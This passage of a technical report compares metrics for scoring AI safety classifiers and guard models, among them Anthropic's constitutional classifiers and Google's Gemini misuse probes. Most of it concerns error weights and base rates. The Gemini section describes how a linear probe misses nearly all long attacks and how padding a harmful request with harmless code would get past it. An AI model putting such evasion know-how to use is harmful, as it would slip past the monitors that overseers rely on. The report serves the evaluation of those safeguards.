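| 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 5.25 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 15.7 | 32.3 |

β² is thus the lowest ratio that Fβ can imply, and only a perfect classifier reaches it. The statement that F3 weights recall nine times as heavily as precision is correct, but it doesn't mean that a missed harm counts as nine false alarms.

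### The argument for F3 in RealVuln

Software security has the same problem as safety classification, because a scanner can miss a real flaw or waste an analyst's time on harmless code. In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) tested 15 scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects with 676 known flaws and 120 harmless passages that look like flaws. They rank the scanners by F3, arguing that an attacker needs only one undetected flaw, while a false alarm takes minutes of an analyst's time. They accept F1 for checks during development, where too many false alarms make programmers ignore the tool, but not for production systems or regulated industries.

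Which system ranks first depends on the metric. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, leads on F1. Kolega.Dev, a scanner that Pellew and Raza disclose they develop, is sixth on F1 but first on F2 and F3.

| | Kolega.Dev | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.9% | 49.8% |
| Precision | 38.8% | 78.5% |
| F1 | 52.4 | 60.9 |
| F2 | 66.5 | 53.7 |
| F3 | 73.0 | 51.7 |
| Cost ratio implied by F3 (own calculation) | 12.7 | 18.3 |

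The result is easy to check without an F-score, which is useful because a vendor that picks a metric on which its own product wins invites suspicion. The published precision and recall imply that Kolega.Dev finds about 210 more flaws than Sonnet and raises about 770 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice if missing a flaw is more than about 3.7 times as bad as raising a false alarm (own calculation). Most security teams would probably accept that trade-off, so Pellew and Raza's preference between these two scanners is reasonable on this benchmark and doesn't depend on the number nine.

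This result may not hold for ordinary code. The test projects have about 26 flaws each, which Pellew and Raza say is more than production code typically has. With a tenth as many flaws and the same number of false alarms, the break-even point would be about 37 false alarms per missed flaw, and Sonnet would lead even on F3, about 46 to 36 (own calculation).

### C_score, a metric with a stated cost ratio

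Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, propose a replacement for F1 that asks the user for the cost ratio, r = c_FN / c_FP:

C_score = (1/precision − 1) × recall + r × (1 − recall)

The first term is the number of false alarms per unsafe item, and the second is r times the share of unsafe items missed. C_score is the weighted number of errors per unsafe item, where a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed unsafe item counts as r. A perfect classifier scores 0, and there is no upper limit. With r = 10, the classifier in the example of 1,000 responses has a C_score of 0.45 + 2 = 2.45.

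Marwah and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five security datasets and chose its threshold twice, once for the highest F1 and once for the lowest C_score. They repeated this with a miss counted as 0.1, 1 and 10 times as costly as a false alarm. When the two costs were unequal, using C_score instead of F1 reduced the cost of errors by 49% on average. Some reduction was inevitable, because C_score is the cost being compared. The average reduction was about 65% when false alarms were ten times as costly as misses, but only 33% when misses were ten times as costly (own calculation), which is closer to most safety uses. F1 never treats a miss as less serious than a false alarm, so it is a particularly bad guide when false alarms matter more.

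In Marwah and colleagues' results for equal costs (r = 1), F1 and C_score choose different thresholds where F1 is low, as expected from the implied ratio. They would choose the same threshold if F1 treated the two errors equally, as both Marwah and colleagues and Pellew and Raza write that it does. I calculated the F1 scores and ratios in this table from the published precision and recall.

| Dataset | F1 at its best threshold | Implied cost ratio | Cost saved by using C_score at r = 1 |
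|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup 99 (network attacks) | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0% |
| UNSW-NB15 (network attacks) | 0.95 | 1.1 | 0% |
| Phishing | 0.95 | 1.1 | 0% |
| Card fraud | 0.80 | 1.5 | 10.6% |
| Internal code audits | 0.58 | 2.4 | 17.2% |

Marwah and colleagues attribute the two exceptions partly to class imbalance and partly to F1's dependence on true positives, which leads it to favour recall. The second explanation matches the formula, since F1 weights a missed harm more heavily than a false alarm by a factor of 1 plus the number of errors per true positive. Class imbalance matters because it tends to increase this factor.

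The experiment also shows that calibration can't be assumed. On the internal data, F1 was highest at a threshold of 0.69, which would be impossible with calibrated probabilities. Marwah and colleagues trained their classifiers on balanced data, but only 13% of this dataset was positive, so the scores were probably too high.

### Ferrer's case for expected cost

Ferrer's analysis separates Fβ into a cost and a second component that is harder to defend. In terms of counts,

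1 − Fβ = (β² × FN + FP) / (β² × U + number flagged)

The numerator is a weighted count of errors in which each missed harm counts as β² false alarms. The first term of the denominator is the same for every classifier on a given test set, but the second grows with every output flagged. If two classifiers have the same numerator, the one that flags more outputs gets the higher Fβ, whether or not the extra flags are correct. Ferrer gives an example with 1,000 items, 100 of them positive, and three classifiers that each make 90 errors. F1 is 0.69 if all 90 are false alarms, 0.55 if half are, and 0.18 if all are misses.

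A safety team may well want that ordering. Ferrer argues that the team should then explicitly assign misses a higher cost. In simulations covering many combinations of errors, F1 agreed better with expected cost among good classifiers when a miss cost twice as much as a false alarm than when the costs were equal. This is consistent with the implied ratio, which is 2 at an F1 of 0.67.

Ferrer gives another reason not to compare Fβ scores from datasets with different base rates. A change in base rate changes the weight of each error, so the two scores are in effect different metrics. In the example of 1,000 responses, 10% are unsafe and F1 implicitly treats a missed harm as 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If half were unsafe and the classifier kept its recall and false positive rate, its F1 would rise from 0.71 to 0.86 although the classifier was no better, and the ratio would fall to 1.3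 (own calculation).

The alternative is the expected cost per output. With b as the base rate,

expected cost = c_FN × b × (1 − recall) + c_FP × (1 − b) × FPR

The base rate here can be the one expected in use instead of the one in the test set, provided recall and FPR stay the same. Dividing the classifier's cost by the cost of flagging everything or flagging nothing, whichever is lower, gives a normalised cost. A value above 1 means that the classifier does worse than the better of those two policies. If a missed harm is as bad as ten false alarms, the example classifier has a normalised cost of 0.27 at a base rate of 10% (own calculation), so its cost is almost three quarters lower than that policy's. In *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (2025), Ferrer makes the same case against Fβ and MCC.

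### Whether F-beta solves the problem

Choosing a larger β helps because it guarantees that a missed harm counts as at least β² false alarms, whereas F1 guarantees only that it counts as at least one. For very good classifiers, the ratio is also nearly constant. With F3, it is 10.1 at a score of 0.9 and 9 at a score of 1. Someone who wants a ratio of about ten and compares only classifiers in that range has little to gain from switching to expected cost.

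For weaker classifiers, switching to Fβ doesn't solve the problem, because a team would have to know the score before choosing β. To match a cost ratio r, the team needs β² = F × (1 + r) − 1, where F is the resulting Fβ score. For r = 10, that means a β of 2.8 if the score is 0.8, but 2.1 if it is 0.5. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues' method for maximising Fβ faces the same circularity. The right costs depend on an optimum that is unknown at the start, so the method trains classifiers for a series of cost ratios and keeps the one with the highest Fβ. The halfway β that Piérard and colleagues calculate doesn't help either, because it doesn't take harm into account.

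The best argument for F1 and Fβ is practical. Few teams can say how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm, and it is easier to agree on a metric that doesn't require them to. But F1 still implies a ratio between the two, which is determined by the classifier's performance. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) note in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that Hand raised a similar objection in 2009 to another popular metric, the area under the ROC curve.

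A metric can weigh missed violations against false alarms explicitly even when the right ratio is uncertain. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the weighted errors over a range of plausible ratios, which requires a classifier that returns probabilities. For judges that return only labels, a break-even ratio serves much the same purpose. People who disagree about whether a missed violation is as bad as 10 false alarms or 100 can still agree that it is worse than 4, which is enough to choose judge A over judge B.

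## Which error should weigh more, and how do deployed systems set the weights?

Which error should weigh more depends mostly on what happens after the classifier flags something. If a flag blocks an answer and nearly all traffic is harmless, false alarms need to be very rare, even if that means missing some harm. If a flag only triggers a second check, recall should come first. Anthropic uses both approaches within one system. Google instead gives separate weights to three kinds of error in its misuse detectors for Gemini. Its results show that a detector can get a good weighted total while missing almost every attack of one kind.

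### How costs can reverse a ranking

Changing the error weights c_FN and c_FP can change which classifier has the lowest expected loss per output, b × c_FN × (1 − recall) + (1 − b) × c_FP × FPR.

The lenient and strict classifiers in Christen and colleagues' example have the same F1, but the lenient one has a recall of 65% and an FPR of 1.7%, while the strict one has a recall of 93.3% and an FPR of 21.1%. For our own calculation, we assume that 1% of outputs in use are unsafe and give each false alarm a weight of 1.

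| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harms per 10,000 outputs | 35 | 7 |
| False alarms per 10,000 outputs | 170 | 2,093 |
| Expected cost per output if a missed harm costs 10 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Expected cost per output if a missed harm costs 100 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The lenient classifier is about four times cheaper with the first set of costs, and the strict one is cheaper with the second. The ranking changes at the cost ratio

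c_FN / c_FP = (1 − b) / b × (difference in FPR) / (difference in recall)

which is 68 here. On the original test set, where 30% of the items were unsafe, the same formula gives 1.6. Someone who looked only at the test set would choose the strict classifier if a missed harm seemed twice as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, that choice makes sense only if a missed harm is at least 68 times as bad.

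### The case for recall

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 prompts, 54.7% of them unsafe. It ranks the guards by recall, on the grounds that missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content, but doesn't say how much riskier. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, 83.97%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard had a recall of 25%, and MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier, had 16%.

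Harsh and colleagues don't list false positive rates, but their recall and precision figures imply them. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Guard | Recall | Precision | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety (8B) | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
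| GPT-OSS Safeguard (20B) | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

Harsh and colleagues argue that high precision can't make up for a recall of 25%, which is hard to dispute when the filter is the only safeguard. Ranking by recall alone is harder to defend, because a program that flagged every prompt would come first. The guard that ranks first here flags almost half of the safe prompts. On this benchmark, Qwen3Guard is a better choice than Nemotron Safety if a miss is at least 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of prompts were unsafe and both guards kept their error rates, that threshold would rise to about 220 times (own calculation).

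Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on counting its "controversial" label as unsafe. If "controversial" counts as safe, its recall falls to 46.8% and it drops to tenth place, but its FPR falls to about 7% (own calculation). GPT-OSS Safeguard has roughly the same FPR but catches only about half as many unsafe prompts. It is therefore worse at telling safe from unsafe on these prompts, and caution about false alarms doesn't fully explain its low recall.

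The false positive rates are less certain than they look in the table. All the safe prompts come from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, which Harsh and colleagues labelled by automated toxicity score, with a cutoff of 0.5. When they lower the cutoff to 0.3, so that only the mildest texts count as safe, Qwen3Guard's FPR is about 25% (own calculation). Many of its apparent false alarms are therefore on borderline text, but even 25% would be far too high for a filter that blocks ordinary users.

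### The case for few false alarms

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype filter that Anthropic built to protect Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because the prototype prioritized recall, it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, a rate the paper calls impractically high.

For the next version, which covered only chemical weapons, they limited the false positive rate (FPR) and looked for the thresholds with the highest recall on jailbreak attempts within those limits. On multi-turn chats from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the unguarded model's FPR. On single-turn WildChat queries, the whole system's FPR could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifiers could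 add at most 5 percentage points.

Limits like these spare a team from estimating how much worse one error is than the other, but they can lead to odd choices near the boundary. If a threshold broke a limit by a hundredth of a percentage point, the team would have to choose a different one, even if it caught far fewer attacks. In this case, the limits still allowed good detection. The guarded model refused 95% of the synthetic jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. A narrow definition of harm makes such limits easier to meet. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

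Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) also put weight on false alarms in *TWGuard*. They work at the laboratories of the telecommunications company Chunghwa Telecom and fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on prompts from Taiwan, about 7% of them unsafe. TWGuard's FPR is 0.037 lower than that of the strongest competing guard, a 94.9% reduction. This implies FPRs of about 0.2% for TWGuard and 3.9% for the competitor, or about 2 and 36 wrongly blocked prompts in every 1,000 if 7% are unsafe (own calculation).

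In TWGuard, the reference labels set part of the weighting. Annotators marked a prompt unsafe only if the system should block it. They marked it safe if it was sensitive or controversial but the chatbot could handle it with a careful answer. Chu and colleagues chose this rule because blocking too much makes a product less usable and blocking too little is risky. A guard that flags a controversial political question raises a false alarm under their labels, but the same flag could count as a correct detection under stricter ones. Two test sets can therefore favour different guards even if both use the same metric.

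### What Anthropic's refusal rates measure

Anthropic's published refusal rates for its first system (0.38%) and its second (0.05%) aren't directly comparable, because the 0.38% is an increase over a baseline. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the model with classifiers refused 0.38 percentage points more than the same model without them. The difference is about 19 conversations and wasn't statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement of the first system.

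The 0.05% is the total share of queries that the second system flagged in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. (In a shadow deployment, a classifier typically runs on live traffic without affecting what users see.) Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* nevertheless presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop.

Cunningham and colleagues give a better comparison in their 2026 paper on the second system. They rebuilt the older design and found that it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the final system's rate is about a third lower (own calculation). Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but they needed far more computing power and were easier to break in tests.

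Neither figure is exactly a false positive rate, because a flag rate is a share of all traffic and includes correct flags:

flag rate = b × recall + (1 − b) × FPR

Calculating the FPR requires knowing which requests were harmful, and the published figures don't include that. If none were, the FPR equals the flag rate, 0.05%. If one query in 5,000 was harmful and the system caught 90% of those, the FPR is 0.032% (own calculation). When harm is this rare, the flag rate is in effect an upper limit on the FPR, so it is useful to an operator without labels. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, which amounts to assuming that every flag was wrong.

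An increase in refusals also differs from an FPR because it excludes requests that a classifier blocks but the model would have refused anyway. The first system's classifiers may therefore have flagged more than 0.38% of conversations.

### How the use changes the answer

Much of the disagreement between these teams comes from what their classifiers are for. Harsh and colleagues scored guards on a fixed set of prompts, more than half of them unsafe, and no user was waiting for an answer. Anthropic's classifiers run on all the traffic of a general chatbot, where a false positive rate of even 1% would block one harmless request in a hundred. Few of the chatbot's requests are harmful, so most of the classifier's errors will be false alarms unless the false positive rate is tiny.

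Anthropic's two-stage systems are the clearest evidence that the weights depend on how a classifier is used, because the same team sets each stage's threshold by a different rule. In an early version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, which prioritizes recall. They set the second stage's threshold so that on its own it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, which limits false alarms.

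This makes sense because the first stage's false alarms get a second check but its misses don't. If the second stage's rates are measured on what the first stage passes on, then

- system recall = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2
- system FPR = FPR of stage 1 × FPR of stage 2

In the final system, the first stage escalates about 5.5% of traffic and the system flags 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges is flagged (own calculation). A single-stage filter that blocked 5.5% of traffic would be unusable.

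A filter that blocks directly can need a much higher threshold than one that only triggers a second check. Suppose a missed harm is as bad as 100 wrongly blocked answers. A filter that blocks directly should then flag anything with a probability of harm of at least about 1%. If a flag only triggers a second check that is a hundredth as bad as a wrong block, and the second check is always right, the threshold falls to 0.01% (own calculation). The second stage's computing budget then limits how many false alarms the first stage can raise. In Anthropic's early version, the second stage used about three times as much compute per exchange but handled only a tenth of the traffic, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total compute.

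A first stage that can also block on its own doesn't have this freedom. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests a system with two thresholds. A classifier that takes little compute passes everything below the lower threshold, blocks everything above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a language model. Only the lower threshold can be set to allow many false alarms, because the language model never reviews what the classifier blocks. With about 8% of queries going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the classifier or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

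Harsh and colleagues rank guards by recall and offer the ranking as guidance for production, where harmful traffic is likely to be much rarer than in their test. For a filter that blocks general traffic, the evidence favours setting a strict limit on the FPR and using recall to choose among the guards that meet it. The recall ranking is more useful to a team that needs a first-stage filter or already expects a large share of its traffic to be harmful.

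### Four filters and medical questions

Medical questions are hard to filter because harmful and legitimate ones can be nearly identical. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on 1,100 dangerous medical queries, on topics such as covert poisoning and lethal doses, and on 1,000 harmless questions from a set based on US medical licensing exams.

| Filter | Harmful queries blocked, of 1,100 | Recall (own calculation) | FPR |
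|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 1,085 | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 1,063 | 96.6% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 1,044 | 94.9% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 506 | 46.0% | 0.2% |

The recall figures here are calculated from Li and colleagues' counts. For two of the filters, the paper prints higher percentages than its counts give, 97.5% for Granite Guardian and 98.5% for ShieldGemma. This affects the ranking. ShieldGemma has almost the same recall as Llama Guard and fewer false alarms if the printed percentages are used, but by the counts it is worse than Granite Guardian on both errors.

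A report that gave only recall would make the first three filters look similar, although Llama Guard blocks nearly twice as many harmless questions as Granite Guardian. A hospital would want its staff to get an answer when they ask which infusion rates of two sedating drugs cause breathing problems in intensive care and how to prevent them, but Llama Guard blocked that question.

Suppose 1% of queries are harmful. Replacing OpenAI's service with Granite Guardian is then worthwhile if a miss is at least 7 times as bad as a false alarm. Replacing Granite Guardian with Llama Guard is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 178 times as bad (own calculation). Most medical chatbot operators would probably accept the first switch, but the second is much more debatable. The exam questions may be easier or harder to recognise as harmless than real questions from patients and doctors, so a hospital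 would need to measure the FPR on its own traffic.

The cost formula assigns no cost to correct decisions, but this test also shows that a correct flag can do harm. Llama Guard reduced the share of dangerous queries that Llama 3.1 8B answered unsafely from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the model's score for safe helpfulness, which rewards safe guidance without harmful detail, fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The filter prevented about 16 unsafe answers and also blocked about a thousand others, which were mostly careful (own calculation). Someone who asks about a lethal dose may badly need a careful answer.

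The expected harm from a miss also depends on the model behind the filter. OpenBioLLM-8B, a model specialised in medicine, gave unsafe answers to 61.8% of the same queries. On average, one of these queries that gets past the filter is therefore about 39 times as likely to produce an unsafe answer from OpenBioLLM-8B as from Llama 3.1 8B (own calculation). A filter for OpenBioLLM-8B should put much more weight on recall than a filter for Llama 3.1 8B.

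### Google's weights for its Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues published an unusually detailed set of weights. They built probes, which are small classifiers that use the internal activations of the model being protected, to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Probes add almost no computation because the model already computes the activations. The results informed the misuse probes that Google now uses in its Gemini products.

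They measure nine error rates, each on its own dataset. Four are false positive rates, on short and long samples of ordinary traffic and on single-turn and multi-turn "hard negatives", which are harmless cybersecurity prompts that resemble attacks. An example is a question about how a famous data breach happened. The other five are miss rates on different kinds of attack. The total error is a weighted average of the nine rates, with these weights:

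- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic
- 5 for misses
- 2 for false alarms on benign look-alikes

For each probe, Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on separate validation data. They want the probe to almost never flag ordinary prompts but accept that it will sometimes flag a look-alike.

These weights apply to error rates, so they combine how bad an error is with how often each kind of prompt occurs. In the cost formula, the weight of the miss rate corresponds to b × c_FN and the weight of the FPR to (1 − b) × c_FP. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a weight of 5 on one attack set and 50 on one traffic set imply that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm (own calculation), even though the false alarm rate has ten times the weight. Look-alikes have a low weight for a similar reason, since a high error rate on a rare kind of prompt affects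 few users.

The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job. The last row is this report's own calculation.

| Error | Weight | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 50 | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 50 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
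| False alarms, short look-alikes | 2 | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, multi-turn look-alikes | 2 | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Misses, short attacks | 5 | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, long attacks | 5 | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses, multi-turn attacks | 5 | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses, known jailbreaks | 5 | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten by an AI | 5 | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
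| Total error as published | | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |
| Total error with the stated weights | | 12.3% | 4.2% | 3.1% |

The linear probe misses 99% of long attacks, but its published total error is only 6.18%, so someone who saw only the total would have no reason to suspect the problem. The probe averages its score over the whole prompt, and a harmful request barely changes the average when almost a million tokens of harmless code surround it. An attacker who knew this could get past the probe nearly every time by pasting in enough code.

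The total stays low because long attacks have little weight in the average. The nine weights add up to 129, so missing every long attack adds only 5/129, or 3.9 percentage points, to a probe's total. A 10-point increase in the FPR on one set of ordinary traffic adds the same amount.

The published totals also don't match the stated weights. They fit a weight of 2 for misses instead of 5 (own calculation), and this changes the ranking. Another linear probe, which uses the highest moving average of its score instead of the overall average, misses only 1.7% of long attacks but flags 13.6% of long ordinary prompts. Its published total is 8.63%, worse than the first probe's 6.18%. With the stated weights, it would beat the first probe, with about 8.5% against 12.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes first either way.

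In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues report results for an earlier choice of weights, in which misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5. They dropped it because the miss rates were extremely high. With those weights, the linear probe misses every long attack and 93% of multi-turn attacks, but its published total is only 1.63%. A probe based on attention (a learned weighting of the tokens) misses 92% of long attacks but ranks third out of 15 classifiers, with a total of 0.94%. Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from first place to eighth, even though it has no threshold to adjust and its labels are the same. These totals, too, fit a miss weight of 0.4 instead of the stated 1 (own calculation).

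Changing the weights in an average can make a failure on one kind of attack more visible, but good results elsewhere can still offset it. When Kramár and colleagues used an AI system, AlphaEvolve, to search for better probe designs, they instead multiplied each error rate by a weight, 200 for false alarms on short ordinary prompts and 4 for misses, and scored each design by the *largest* result. By that rule, a 99% miss rate on long attacks would give a result of about 4, compared with about 2 for the linear probe's false alarms on short prompts (own calculation). The long attacks would then determine the probe's score, and improvements on ordinary traffic could not offset them.

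## What happens to the metrics when harmful outputs are rare?

When harmful outputs are rare, even a good classifier flags more safe outputs than harmful ones. Precision and F1 therefore fall, even though recall and the false positive rate (FPR) stay the same. For the same reason, a judge used to measure how often a model produces harmful outputs will usually overestimate that rate. Researchers can correct the estimate if they know the judge's recall and FPR, but at low base rates a small error in the FPR can make the corrected rate very inaccurate.

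### Precision and F1 at three base rates

At a base rate of b, a classifier correctly flags recall × b of all outputs and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − b). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + FPR × (1 − b))

A flag multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe by the recall divided by the false positive rate. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, it multiplies them by 95. When 1% of outputs are unsafe, a flag therefore raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 95 to 99, so a flagged output is still slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe.

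The table applies this classifier to 100,000 outputs at three base rates.

| Base rate | Unsafe outputs caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 99% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% | 0.16 |

From the first row to the last, false alarms only double, while the number of unsafe outputs caught falls by a factor of 500. A developer could truthfully publish an F1 of 0.97 from a balanced benchmark, but an operator who sees one unsafe output in a thousand would measure an F1 of 0.16 with the same classifier. Balanced accuracy is 0.97 in all three rows.

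Better recall hardly improves precision at the lowest base rate. If the classifier caught every unsafe output, precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 49%, and reaching 90% would require an FPR of about 0.01%.

Pinterest has this problem when it measures what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model labels a sample of posts every day. They calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content, an FPR of 0.1% makes about half the detections false. They therefore write the labelling prompt to get the lowest FPR that still allows acceptable recall.

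### When recall and FPR change too

The table assumes that only the numbers of safe and unsafe outputs change, and that the mix of cases within each class stays the same. In practice, that mix often changes too, which can change the FPR. In Google's tests, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an FPR of 0.3% on short ordinary prompts but 14.1% on short harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The overall FPR would be about 0.44% if these look-alikes made up 1% of an operator's safe prompts, and about 1.7% if they made up 10% (own calculation).

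Recall can shift in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on attacks rewritten by an AI, so its recall would fall if attackers started using AI to rewrite their prompts. A new jailbreak that spreads online can raise the base rate and lower recall at the same time.

The choice of test cases also matters. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. It then checked an automatic scorer, which labels whether a response makes an unsupported claim, against labels from another language model, not from people. One audit of the scorer deliberately included many difficult responses, and the other sampled evenly across models and prompts. I calculated the error rates below from the published counts.

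| | Difficult cases (550) | Balanced sample (288) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 31% | 43% |
| Recall | 66% | 97% |
| FPR | 14% | 11% |
| Precision | 68% | 87% |

The difference in base rate alone would have raised precision from 68% to 78%. The rest of the increase comes from the different error rates, mostly the higher recall (own calculation). A collection of hard cases is useful for finding failures, but its results don't estimate everyday performance, even after they are adjusted to a realistic base rate. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by having people check posts drawn with the same random procedure as the daily sample.

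### The harm rate that a judge reports

When researchers use a judge to measure how often a model is unsafe, they usually publish the share of outputs that it flags, which is the flag rate from the previous section:

reported rate = recall × b + FPR × (1 − b)

The reported rate of unsafe outputs equals FPR + (recall − FPR) × b, where b is the true rate, so a model that never produces anything unsafe still gets a reported rate equal to the judge's FPR. With a judge that has 95% recall and a 1% FPR, the reported rate is 48% when the true rate is 50%, 1.9% when it is 1%, and 1.1% when it is 0.1%, which is about 11 times the true rate.

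False alarms and missed harms cancel out, leaving the reported rate correct, only at a base rate of

b = FPR / (FPR + 1 − recall)

For this judge, that is about 17%. Below it the judge overstates the harm rate, and above it the judge understates it.

F1 does not measure the size of this error, because its denominator adds false alarms and missed harms together, whereas in a reported rate they offset each other. The lenient and strict classifiers from the earlier example have the same F1, but when the true harm rate is 30%, the lenient one gives a reported rate of 20.7% and the strict one 42.8%. A laboratory that compared them only on F1 might treat them as interchangeable, yet switching from the lenient one to the strict one would roughly double its model's reported harm rate.

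### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for b gives an estimate of the true rate:

b = (reported rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Many papers write it with specificity, as (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1). The denominator is Youden's J in either form. The correction gives 30% for both the strict and the lenient classifier; for the lenient one, the calculation is (20.7 − 1.7) / (65.0 − 1.7).

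Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, applied the correction to a security scan. They examined 31,132 "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents, and their scanner flagged 26.1% as vulnerable. To find the scanner's error rates, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. The scanner had caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones (a recall of 82.5%) and passed 129 of the 137 harmless ones (a specificity of 94.2%). The corrected rate is

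(0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) = 0.203 / 0.767 = 26.5%

The scanner's high specificity only partly explains the small change, although Liu and colleagues give it as the reason. With these error rates, false alarms and misses cancel out when about 25% of skills are vulnerable, and the true rate happens to be close to that. If only 5% of skills had been vulnerable, the same scanner would have flagged 9.7%, almost twice the true figure (own calculation).

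The corrected rate is also less certain than the size of the scan suggests, because it depends on error rates from 200 hand-labelled skills. Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 23.1% to 30.2%, but applying their stated method to their counts gives a wider interval of roughly 21.5% to 31.5% (own calculation). Labelling more skills by hand would narrow the interval, while scanning more would barely change it.

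Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected rate to keep the metric simple. They switch to the corrected rate when the FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. For a violation measured at 0.1% of views, an FPR of 0.01% is enough to meet the first condition.

### Judges that err in one direction

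Two audits of safety judges against human labels found many false alarms and almost no missed harms. The first is from *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether office assistants become less safe as they accumulate memories of earlier tasks. Each assistant answered the same message with and without its memory, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged both answers. A typical violation was passing on one patient's details in a reply to another. A human annotator then checked 855 pairs of answers.

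In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for models that take spoken requests. For the audit, annotators labelled 500 responses from five such models without knowing which model wrote each response, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided. The percentages in the table are this report's own calculations from the published counts.

| | Assistants with memory | Assistants without memory | Audio models |
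|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs caught / missed | 175 / 2 | 79 / 4 | 183 / 3 |
| False alarms / safe outputs passed | 112 / 566 | 35 / 737 | 43 / 271 |
| Recall | 98.9% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| FPR | 16.5% | 4.5% | 13.7% |
| Unsafe according to humans | 20.7% | 9.7% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 33.6% | 13.3% | 45.2% |

Both teams call their published harm rates upper bounds, which is reasonable for samples like these. With the error rates in the last column, a judge overstates the harm rate unless at least about 90% of the responses are really unsafe (own calculation).

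However, an upper bound on each rate is not an upper bound on the difference between two rates. Memory raised the share of unsafe answers by 20 percentage points according to the judge, but by only 11 (own calculation) according to the human annotator. Most of the extra 9 points come from the judge's higher false positive rate on answers written with memory.

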